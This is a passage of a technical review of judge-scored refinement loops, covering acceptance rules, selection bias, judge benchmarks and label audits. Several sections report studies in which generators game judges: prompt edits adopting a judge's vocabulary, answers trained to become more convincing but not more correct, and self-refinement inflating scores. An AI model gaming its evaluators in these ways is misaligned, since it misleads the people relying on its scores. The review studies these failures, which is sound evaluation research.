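*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tests a rule for accepting single updates to models that classify rows of data. The method divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain, the fifth percentile of 20,000 resamples, is above 0.5 points.

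Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of the updates accepted by the greedy rule did not improve results on separate data. BRIDGE cut this share to at most 1.7 per cent. It also rejected many useful updates, keeping only 34 to 80 per cent of the greedy rule's accepted updates whose real gain exceeded 0.5 points.

*SAGE* is the strongest evidence that a stricter acceptance rule helps over whole runs. Its rule produced a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing the versions item by item accounted for 6.2 points, and adding the statistical test accounted for the other 2.5. But the thresholds were tuned on held-out data, and the published scores have no error margins. The loop also reused its validation items, so the test doesn't limit the number of false acceptances over a run.

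Hu and Tang found no such benefit. They compared greedy acceptance against a McNemar test, select-then-confirm, and a pilot-based gate, which sets its threshold from how often rewrites helped in earlier runs. The table shows their results for the smaller model on TREC.

| Rule | Real gain, 16 items | Harmful changes accepted | Real gain, 64 items | Harmful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
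| Greedy | 13.7 | 4 of 22 | 18.5 | 8 of 35 |
| McNemar test | 6.3 | 0 of 2 | 14.6 | 2 of 12 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 0 of 10 | 17.7 | 3 of 23 |
| Pilot-based gate | 12.4 | 1 of 12 | 20.2 | 4 of 22 |

The stricter rules accepted fewer harmful changes but also missed useful ones. Across the four combinations of model and task with 16 items, select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, and the pilot-based gate finished 2.1 points below it. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed an advantage.

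The same study did find that stricter rules helped with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-based gate raised it by 0.28. PACE raised it by only 0.02, because eight wins are rare with so few items. Hu and Tang did not test the published version of PACE over whole runs.

These results are partly compatible. Shawn and Sunaryono mainly counted false acceptances, which stricter rules clearly reduce, but final quality also depends on the improvements a rule misses. When items are reused, the incumbent's inflated score may already make greedy acceptance stricter.

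The disagreement with *SAGE* is harder to explain, since both studies measured whole runs. Unlike any of Hu and Tang's rules, *SAGE* limits how many solved items an edit may break. Its loops also edited longer documents for agents. A developer can't assume either result will apply to a different loop. A stricter rule makes most sense when a bad revision does more harm than a missed improvement.

### When a judge provides the scores

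The loop experiments above scored answers against known labels, so their random error came mainly from the choice of questions and, in some runs, from variation in the model's answers. A language-model judge adds its own errors, which may be the main source of noise when a loop revises a single essay. If four revisions have a true spread of 0.2 points out of 10 and the judge's noise is 0.4, the winner's score will exceed the average revision's by about 0.46 points on average, but only 0.09 points of that lead will reflect better quality.

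Real judges can be weak at choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested one on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer captured 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. The judge gave tied scores to 67 per cent of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21 to 61 per cent.

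More candidates also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking out a verified piece of agent work when there were four to seven faulty alternatives than when there was only one. Some of this drop comes from the larger number of comparisons. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right in 90 per cent of single comparisons would rank the best of six candidates above all five others only 59 per cent of the time.

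### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items each round | Luck carried over from earlier rounds | Luck in choosing this round's winner, and judge bias |
| Averaging repeated judgements | Random variation between judge calls | Luck in the choice of items, and bias shared by the calls |
| A separate final test | The selection effect in the reported gain | Sampling error, and bias if the same judge does the scoring |

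Averaging four independent judge calls halves the random error in the score but leaves biases such as the half-point bonus for length. Adding different judges doesn't remove the errors they share. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) notes that judges from the same model family make related errors, although a calibrated combination of 38 judges still did slightly better than using one from each of nine families.

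A final test can require fairly few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses to score candidates. Those loops had overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average, and the test removed that bias. A typical single estimate was still off by 5.7 points, nearly as much as the average real gain of 6.2, so detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

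The test stays separate only while its results don't influence the loop. If a developer runs it after every round and keeps the highest-scoring version, the test becomes part of the selection and the winner's curse returns. New items also can't correct a judge's preferences, so people need to label the final test or check its facts against sources.

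## How agreement with people changes as the loop optimises

Testing on fresh items removes luck from a loop's reported gain, but not the effect of the judge's preferences, which the loop revises towards in every round. A judge that agreed with people about the first drafts can therefore agree with them much less about the final ones, even if the judge is unchanged.

### How a rare error becomes common

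Suppose a judge agrees with people about every essay except those containing an invented statistic, which it mistakes for good evidence. If 2 in 100 first drafts contain one, the judge will agree with people about 98 per cent of a validation sample of 100 drafts. A loop then writes 16 candidates in each round and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The chance that at least one of the 16 contains an invented statistic is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28 per cent. Over five rounds, or 80 candidates, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If such a draft always wins and later drafts keep the statistic, the judge will be wrong about four in five of the loop's final essays.

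Selection alone is enough to cause this, even if the generator has no information about the judge. Feedback speeds it up. If the critique includes a request for evidence, far more than 2 per cent of the candidates may contain an invented statistic.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the same mechanism in systems that retrain a model, choose among its outputs or rewrite its prompt. In one production system, a prompt edit raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects. Such an edit can do more damage than a false claim in one essay, because the system reuses the prompt for every later input.

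A constant bias, such as one extra point for every text, doesn't grow this way because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The dangerous errors depend on something the generator can change, such as length or vocabulary. Wahi also cites work showing that true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

The best-known pattern is a rise followed by a fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it in 2022 for reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. As training raised the reward model's score, an independent measure of quality first improved and then declined.

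### An essay loop with human raters

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested a text-revision loop against human ratings. They ran 23 personal essays people had written for college applications through five rounds each of criticism and rewriting. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. The loop had no gate, so each rewrite replaced the previous version. The judge gave scores out of 10 overall and for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style.

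Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three of them read each version, and nobody read two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Conventions was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, people saw no further improvement after the first rewrite or thought the later versions were worse. GPT-4 also scored the essays too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the two sets of scores did not move in opposite directions.

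Pan and colleagues also had the judge model score each essay outside the loop, using the same rubric but without the earlier conversation. These scores stayed close to the human ones for GPT-3.5's essays, so the inflated scores in the loop came from the judge's part in the conversation. A judge given earlier drafts and its own comments may score later drafts higher simply because they are revisions.

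Pan and colleagues suspected that the author and judge were coming to misread the rubric in the same way. To test this, they varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 essays, so the test could have missed a real gap.

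They also suggest that the edits push the essays towards text that the model wrongly rates highly. That is hard to reconcile with the scores from the second copy of the model, which did not overrate the same essays when it read them without the conversation. Either way, the result is another reason to judge each candidate in a fresh conversation.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with human raters and newer models. The patent-drafting study described earlier comes closest, because it includes judge scores from several rounds and some ratings by a professional. Koike-Akino and colleagues ran their revision loop on nine inventions at two levels of reasoning, with and without the judge's report. The table shows the judge's average overall scores out of 10.

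| Reasoning level | First draft | Round four, with report | Round four, without report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest** | 5.43 | 6.71 | 6.33 |
| **Extra high** | 6.26 | 7.18 | 6.73 |

Scores kept rising with the report but tended to level off without it. Even so, revising without feedback produced about 70 per cent of the gain at the lowest reasoning level and half of it at the higher one.

A patent attorney also scored 22 of the drafts. The judge's overall scores correlated with the attorney's at 0.717 but were 1.85 points higher on average, more than the whole gain in either loop. The judge ranked the figures much as the attorney did, but not the strength of the claims. The correlation was also fairly high (0.624) for how fully the draft disclosed the invention, but only 0.042 for how well the application would withstand legal challenges. A loop could therefore raise the overall score by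 improving the figures and description while leaving the claims no stronger.

Koike-Akino and colleagues report no attorney scores for successive rounds, so it is unclear whether the attorney would have seen any improvement. A high correlation across drafts of different inventions is not enough to tell, as the four-essay example showed.

The same judge wrote the reports and graded the revisions. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the judge giving feedback and the judge scoring the results share errors, those errors look like improvement.

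Quality can also fall in a loop for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into HTML, criticise the result and revise it seven times. A fixed formula scored each version from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the correct table. On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772. The loop made 42 per cent of the tables worse and 24 per cent better.

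Kim then removed the judge's comments and just asked the model to improve each table. Across the 99 tables that went through both versions, quality fell as much as it had with the comments. The comments therefore didn't cause the decline, which seems to have come from repeated rewriting. Without this control, the decline could easily have been mistaken for reward hacking.

The judge did fail as a gate. Picking the best of the eight versions of each financial table would have raised the average by 0.019, but picking the one with the highest judge score lowered it by 0.006 to 0.018, depending on how Kim broke ties. On 272 tables from other documents, the judge's choices achieved only 20 to 28 per cent of the possible gain. Judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, tested on smaller samples of the financial tables, were not clearly better than choosing at random.

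### When wrong answers become more convincing

A fresh copy of the judge gave accurate scores in the essay experiment, but this check doesn't always work. *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, published in July 2026, reports a case where the answers changed in ways that misled other judges too. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of a set of school maths problems and accepted or rejected them without seeing the correct answers. The model was then trained to favour the kind of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge passed 94 per cent of answers to new problems, up from 72 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

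The original judge, left untrained, accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers produced before the training and 89 per cent of those produced after it. The wrong answers it accepted after the training were well structured and, on average, shorter, but they contained faulty arithmetic. The judge's pass rate did not become inflated when the training instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key.

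The size of the gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. With accuracy *A*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*,

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *A*)(1 − *c*) − *A*(1 − *s*).

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. The gap is largest, at 1 − *A*, when the judge accepts everything.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
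|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, with little room for reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Maths, with full reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

This limit is mostly arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, although the study calls it falsifiable. The experiment's main contribution is to show how close the gap can get to the limit. The most dramatic result also depends on an answer format chosen to keep the model from reasoning at length. A loop has much more room for this kind of failure if the generator usually gets the task wrong than if most of its candidates are already good.

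The failure doesn't always occur, even when accuracy is low. When Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, the pass rate became inflated in only three of five training runs.

Most refinement loops don't retrain the generator, but choosing among many candidates can have a similar effect. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With a single program per problem, the share it approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When it chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

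### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could have caught most of the maths errors, since it solved 93 per cent of the problems without seeing a candidate's answer. When told to rework each problem with the candidate's answer in view, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. Both acceptance rates come from a sample of 128 problems. The candidate's answer could remain visible throughout, so the important change was that the judge wrote down its own answer first.

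This method helps only if the judge can do the task itself. In the coding experiment, having the judge write its own program first cut the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it raised the gap from 59 to 64 points because most of that judge's own programs were wrong.

A September 2026 reply, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), examines this weakness. In its loop, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the best two from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the loop, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. Gozel counted a program as an evaluation failure if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

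The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run were failures of this kind. One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers, and the other was to read lengths of time written as text. Each method was run twice on each task.

| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging ranges** | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| **Reading durations** | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the winning program wrongly merged ranges that didn't touch. The ordinary judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. The problem went away when the judge answered first.

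In the second task, the judge's program was wrong because it accepted badly formed input. One answer-first run ended with programs that scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program, while the loop's reported score was 0.99. The other answer-first run recovered to 0.958. Both runs with ordinary judging ended with fully correct programs.

Gozel proposes checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the task, a check that cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 solved the range-merging task in only one of three separate attempts, so the perfect result on that task may have depended on the judge happening to start with a correct program. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it all three times. When Haiku was the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs in the run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A developer should therefore test the judge on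 the task at hand instead of relying on the model's general ability.

The experiment covers only four small programming tasks, and two of them were so easy that no gap appeared. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they can fail. The hidden tests and run records are public, so others can check the counts.

Both studies compare judges with known answers or hidden tests, not with human ratings. The method also works best when a task has one correct answer. A judge that wrote its own essay first might mark down a good candidate essay for taking a different approach, just as the reference summaries led a judge to reject true sentences in news summaries.

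### Errors the model cannot fix

A judge may also miss the errors that its own model struggles to correct. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests. One error, for example, made a command for deleting inactive user accounts delete every account. A model then revised each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

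The most informative cases are those in which only the revision with feedback fixed the planted error. The judge preferred that revision 80.9 per cent of the time when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but only 54.6 per cent of the time when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found lower rates, 54 and 34 per cent, with feedback from real conversations. Those figures are less reliable because the model that labelled which revisions had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

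Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini picked the corrected version 87.7 per cent of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2 per cent when it needed feedback to fix it. Some errors may be harder for any model to notice, so the difference doesn't prove that using the same model to revise and judge is the cause.

This pattern would still make agreement fall during a run. In the early rounds, the generator fixes the errors it can find, so more and more of the remaining errors are ones a similar judge is likely to miss. If a user then points out one of those errors and the generator corrects it, the gate may reject the correction.

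### Judges from different model families

A natural remedy is to add judges from other developers, which helps to the extent that their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlapped among nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

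Kohli converted the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On a second dataset, the panel was right on 77.7 per cent of items and the best judge on 84.2 per cent, although a developer without labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

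Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 combinations of judge model and prompt that checked product information. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges amounted to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

Newer models show the same overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing text. On all seven sets of graded ratings, including those of learner essays and chatbot replies, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was wrong but very confident, the three language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0 per cent of the time, compared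 with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of these mistakes.

Some of this agreement may come from how the labels were made rather than a fault in the judges. The human raters had each benchmark's instructions, while the judges worked from rewritten rubrics that may have left out conventions the raters followed. The effect on a refinement loop is similar either way, because judges who share an interpretation that people don't hold will approve the same unwanted revisions.

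All three of these studies used fixed items. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models judged answers from a generator that had trained only against the Qwen judge. The panel, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, accepted 44 per cent of the wrong answers the generator gave before training and 55 per cent of those it gave afterwards. The 55 per cent figure is the lowest of three runs, which averaged 65 per cent.

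Shared errors explain only part of this. After training, the three judges individually accepted 91, 57 and 92 per cent of the wrong answers, so a panel with independent errors would still have accepted 47 per cent. More worryingly, training against one judge also raised the acceptance rates of the other two. When the generator trained against the whole panel, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 per cent. Acceptance of wrong answers by a larger Qwen judge not used in the training rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

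### Where optimising against a judge has helped

The best evidence that people can prefer a judge's choices comes from research on writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a small model to score writing quality, using AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited. The training data therefore paired drafts with their revisions, which is the comparison a gate has to make.

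One study generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Nine experienced writers then ranked the first draft, a random edit and the edit that a scoring model rated highest, with three writers ranking each set. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. The gap between the two edits shows that the scoring model added something beyond the benefit of editing.

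Chakrabarty and colleagues report a main result of 66 per cent, which they describe in one place as how often experts preferred the selected text and in another as how often the experts and the model agreed. The rate was 72.2 per cent when the model's scores for two texts differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55 per cent of the time. The model might therefore be little better than chance at predicting a writer's preference late in a loop, when revisions are often close in quality.

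This was also a single choice among 20 edits. The generator did not revise again in response to the scores, so any qualities the scoring model overvalued could not build up over repeated revisions. The result supports using a specialised judge to pick a revision but doesn't show that the judge's choices would still match the writers' after five rounds.

Repeated optimisation has worked in at least one setting where the answers could be checked. *RLSR* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on integration problems with GPT-4o as the judge. The model's average performance rose from 50 to 67 per cent, although GPT-4o scored 42 per cent on the same benchmark. A judge can therefore help a generator that is better at the task than the judge. Integration may be especially favourable, because a judge can often check an answer by differentiating it, which is easier than finding the answer. Smaller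 judges in the same study needed careful prompts to stop the generator from exploiting them.

Zhang and colleagues found gains after one round of feedback, as scored by another model. These gains also came from a fairly constrained process, in which the judge chose one to three improvements from a fixed list of eight before writing its comments. The stronger of the two judges produced larger gains.

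The judges in these favourable cases had advantages that the failing ones lacked. The writing model had learned from expert revisions, and GPT-4o was judging answers that are often easy to check. Qwen3-4B succeeded when it worked out the maths answer first, but failed when it assessed how convincing an answer looked. For a task like the town-centre essay, which has no single correct answer, the closest equivalents are checking each factual claim against a source and using a judge whose preferences have matched those of the intended readers on real revisions.

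The studies also differed in how much they optimised. Two of the three favourable studies involved one choice or one revision, while most of the failures came from repeated rounds, further training or a choice among many candidates. The essay experiment fits this pattern, since human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first rewrite with GPT-3.5. It is the only one of these experiments that collected human ratings over successive rounds, so it remains unknown how quickly a current judge loses agreement with people.

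## Benchmarks for judges and how reliable they are

A developer choosing a judge can start with its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of test items that anyone can run. Researchers build a benchmark by collecting two or more answers to each of many questions and labelling one answer as the best. The judge's score is how often it picks that answer. The label may come from people's votes or from a check, such as comparing a maths solution with the known answer.

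The source of the labels determines what a high score means. If the labels are votes, a judge scores well by sharing the voters' tastes, for example by picking the livelier ending for the town-centre essay. When the labels come from checked answers, it scores well by noticing mistakes, such as an invented figure in that essay, even in an answer that most readers would prefer.

### Four widely used benchmarks

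RewardBench, released in 2024, contains pairs of answers from earlier datasets on chat, safety and reasoning, with labels checked by hand. It mainly tests reward models, but it can also test language-model judges.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, built mostly from unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Each question usually comes with four answers, only one of them right. The labelling method varies by topic. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, while a program checked whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". A section called Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good judge scores every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Similarly,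 a gate should not strongly prefer either the incumbent or a revision that only rewords it.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses hard questions that GPT-4o, answering each several times, got right only some of the time. Each item pairs a right answer with a wrong one. The judge sees the pair in both orders and gets no credit if its choice changes. A judge that chose at random each time would therefore score 25 per cent, although Tan and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the score for guessing. Reward models have an advantage over judges because they score each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect them.

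*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has labels for both human preference and correctness. The preference part contains votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. The correctness part has 32 answers to each question, all from the same model, and a program checks which are correct.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of labels | Score from guessing | Top score in early tests |
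|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | 2,985 pairs | Earlier datasets, checked by hand | 50% | Over 95% (2025) |
| **RewardBench 2** | 1,865 questions | Programs, language models and people | 25% | 84.1% (2025) |
| **JudgeBench** | 350 pairs | Known answers and unit tests | 25% | 80.9% (2025) |
| **PPE, votes** | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena users | 50% | 68.6% (2024) |
| **PPE, correctness** | 2,555 questions | Known answers and programs | 50% | 69% (2024) |

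All of these scores are more than a year old, so newer judges may do better. The judge's prompt also affects its score. GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent on JudgeBench with a simple prompt and 56.6 per cent with one that told it to write its own answer first. On PPE's correctness test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59 per cent with one standard prompt and 68 per cent with another. A developer who writes a new prompt can't assume the published score still applies.

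### Wrong and disputed labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels by giving 114 models 20,986 items from four judge benchmarks and three factual tests. When a label is right, stronger models should agree with it more often than weaker ones. If agreement falls as models get stronger, the label is probably wrong. Land and Bikel express this with a formula from educational testing:

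chance of agreeing with the label = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

- θ is the model's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty.
- *a* controls how sharply agreement changes with ability.
- *c* is the agreement expected from a very weak model, and *d* is the agreement expected from an extremely strong one.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

They fitted the formula to each item twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0, and flagged the item if the second version fitted better. For example, the method would flag an item if 60 per cent of weak models but only 10 per cent of strong ones agreed with its label.

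Land and Bikel dropped the items on which the models all agreed or had no clear favourite. The method flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the items, using several strong models' opinions, and found a wrong or subjective label in 81 per cent of the flagged items and 3 per cent of the others. If both rates are right, the method caught about 700 such labels and missed about 550.

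| Benchmark | Items flagged | Part with the highest share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | 86 of 2,126 (4%) | Chat, 13% |
| **RewardBench 2, without Ties** | 139 of 1,373 (10%) | Precise instructions, 21% |
| **JudgeBench** | 21 of 241 (9%) | Knowledge, 14% |
| **RM-Bench** | 596 of 9,102 (7%) | Hard chat, 32% |

Many errors came from mechanical labelling rules. In RewardBench 2's section on precise instructions, the answer labelled correct is the only one that meets the added constraint, even if another answer is more useful to the user. Malik and colleagues had checked these items by hand for this problem. Other errors came from older datasets that benchmark builders had copied without rechecking. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labelled as better included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

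The audit has no full set of human labels to confirm its results. If strong models make the same mistake, the method will flag a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may make that mistake too. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

Models often disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs as suspicious in HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro found errors in 191 of the flagged pairs. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The share of flagged labels counted as wrong could therefore be 42, 26 or 8 per cent, depending on whether the auditor relies on Gemini alone, requires two models to agree, or requires all three.

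Judges sometimes disagree about which answer is better because they prioritise different qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges choose between answers and also compare them on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the comparisons on individual qualities, after the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias. Agreement was lower on some important qualities, including factual accuracy (64.2 per cent). Benchmarks also differ in the qualities they reward. The preferred answers tend to be wordier in Nectar, a preference dataset, but less wordy in PPE's correctness data, so a judge that favours long answers would have an advantage on the first and a disadvantage on the second.

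Label errors can also change which judge ranks first. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the 2025 RewardBench 2 results by 2.0 points. Land and Bikel found that it agreed with 78 per cent of the flagged labels on judge benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38 per cent. If a tenth of RewardBench 2's labels are suspect, an extra 40 points of agreement on those items would add about 4 points to its score, twice its lead. This estimate is rough because the 78 per cent figure combines several benchmarks.

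### Leakage and saturation

One explanation for the Skywork result is that the model saw some of the labels in training. It learned from 40 million pairs drawn from public preference data, the kind benchmark builders also use. Another is that its developers made choices that happened to raise its benchmark scores. Skywork has not released the training data, so Land and Bikel can't tell which explanation is right.

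Tan and colleagues suspect leakage in RewardBench too. The best models scored up to 97 per cent on its maths and coding items, and one of its maths sources, PRM800K, is widely used to train reward models. Scores this high also leave little room to distinguish between judges.

RewardBench 2 used previously unpublished questions, which reduced the risk of leakage at first, but the benchmark has been public since 2025. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their data may leak too. They can replace the voting data with new votes from Chatbot Arena, which would also cover newer models.

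Wrong labels also limit how high a meaningful score can be. If four in five of JudgeBench's flagged labels are wrong, a judge that made no mistakes would score about 93 per cent on the items Land and Bikel examined. Above that level, a higher score could just mean that a judge agrees with more of the wrong labels.

### Style as a clue to the answer

A judge can also score well without detecting the difference an item was supposed to test. RewardBench often pairs answers from different models. If the stronger model uses neater headings and fuller sentences, a judge can usually pick the right answer by its appearance.

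RM-Bench varies style on purpose, but its labels can still be easy to predict. Cao and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of each judge's comparisons on the 87 qualities to predict which answer was labelled better in a benchmark. For several judges, the predictions matched RM-Bench's labels almost perfectly, which the researchers attribute to clear differences in style.

JudgeBench avoids much of this problem by taking both answers in a pair from the same model, but this makes the test harder for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 per cent on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8 per cent on pairs made from its own answers. Claude's pairs were also harder for other judges, so self-judging explains only part of the drop. A developer who uses one model as both generator and judge should still expect it to do worse than its published JudgeBench score, which comes from GPT-4o's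 answers.

### Whether a high score predicts usefulness

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by using each one to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. Chatbot Arena users then compared the trained models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. Four of the nine trained models did no better than the original. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce models that people liked less.

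This doesn't prove that RewardBench is misleading in general. The researchers chose popular models with high RewardBench scores, and chance can easily distort a correlation among nine similar scores. PPE's own scores correlated at 0.77 with the results, but the researchers compared many measures and topics using the same nine models. The best of many correlations is likely to be too high, just as the winning score among several revisions is. The two Athene reward models came first and second, and Frick and some of the other researchers had helped develop them.

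Malik and colleagues used a larger sample of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. In experiments with 17 reward models, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models if they were well matched to the model in training. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they were built on a different base model from the model in training.

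A benchmark may predict a single choice better than the outcome of repeated optimisation. In one PPE test, a reward model picks from sets of 1 to 32 answers, and the test records how often the pick is correct. On one set of programming tasks, many reward models' picks got worse as the number of answers increased, because larger sets were more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrated.

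### JETTS: testing judges by the results they produce

JETTS, the benchmark in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, measures how much a judge improves a generator's results. Zhou and colleagues tested 10 judges with 8 generators on maths, programming and following instructions. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Reranking:** the judge picks the best of ten complete answers.
- **Beam search:** the generator writes ten possible next lines, the judge keeps the best five, and the process repeats until the answer is finished.
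- **Refinement:** the judge criticises an answer, the generator revises it up to nine times, and the judge picks the best version.

The first two tasks use a measure called normalised helpfulness:

*h* = (judge's result − default result) ÷ (best possible result − default result)

The default result comes from the answer the generator gives when it always chooses the most likely next word. The best possible result comes from always choosing the best available answer. If the default answers are right 60 per cent of the time and perfect choices would be right 80 per cent, a judge whose choices are right 64 per cent has an *h* of 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. A negative *h* means that the judge's choices gave worse results than the default.

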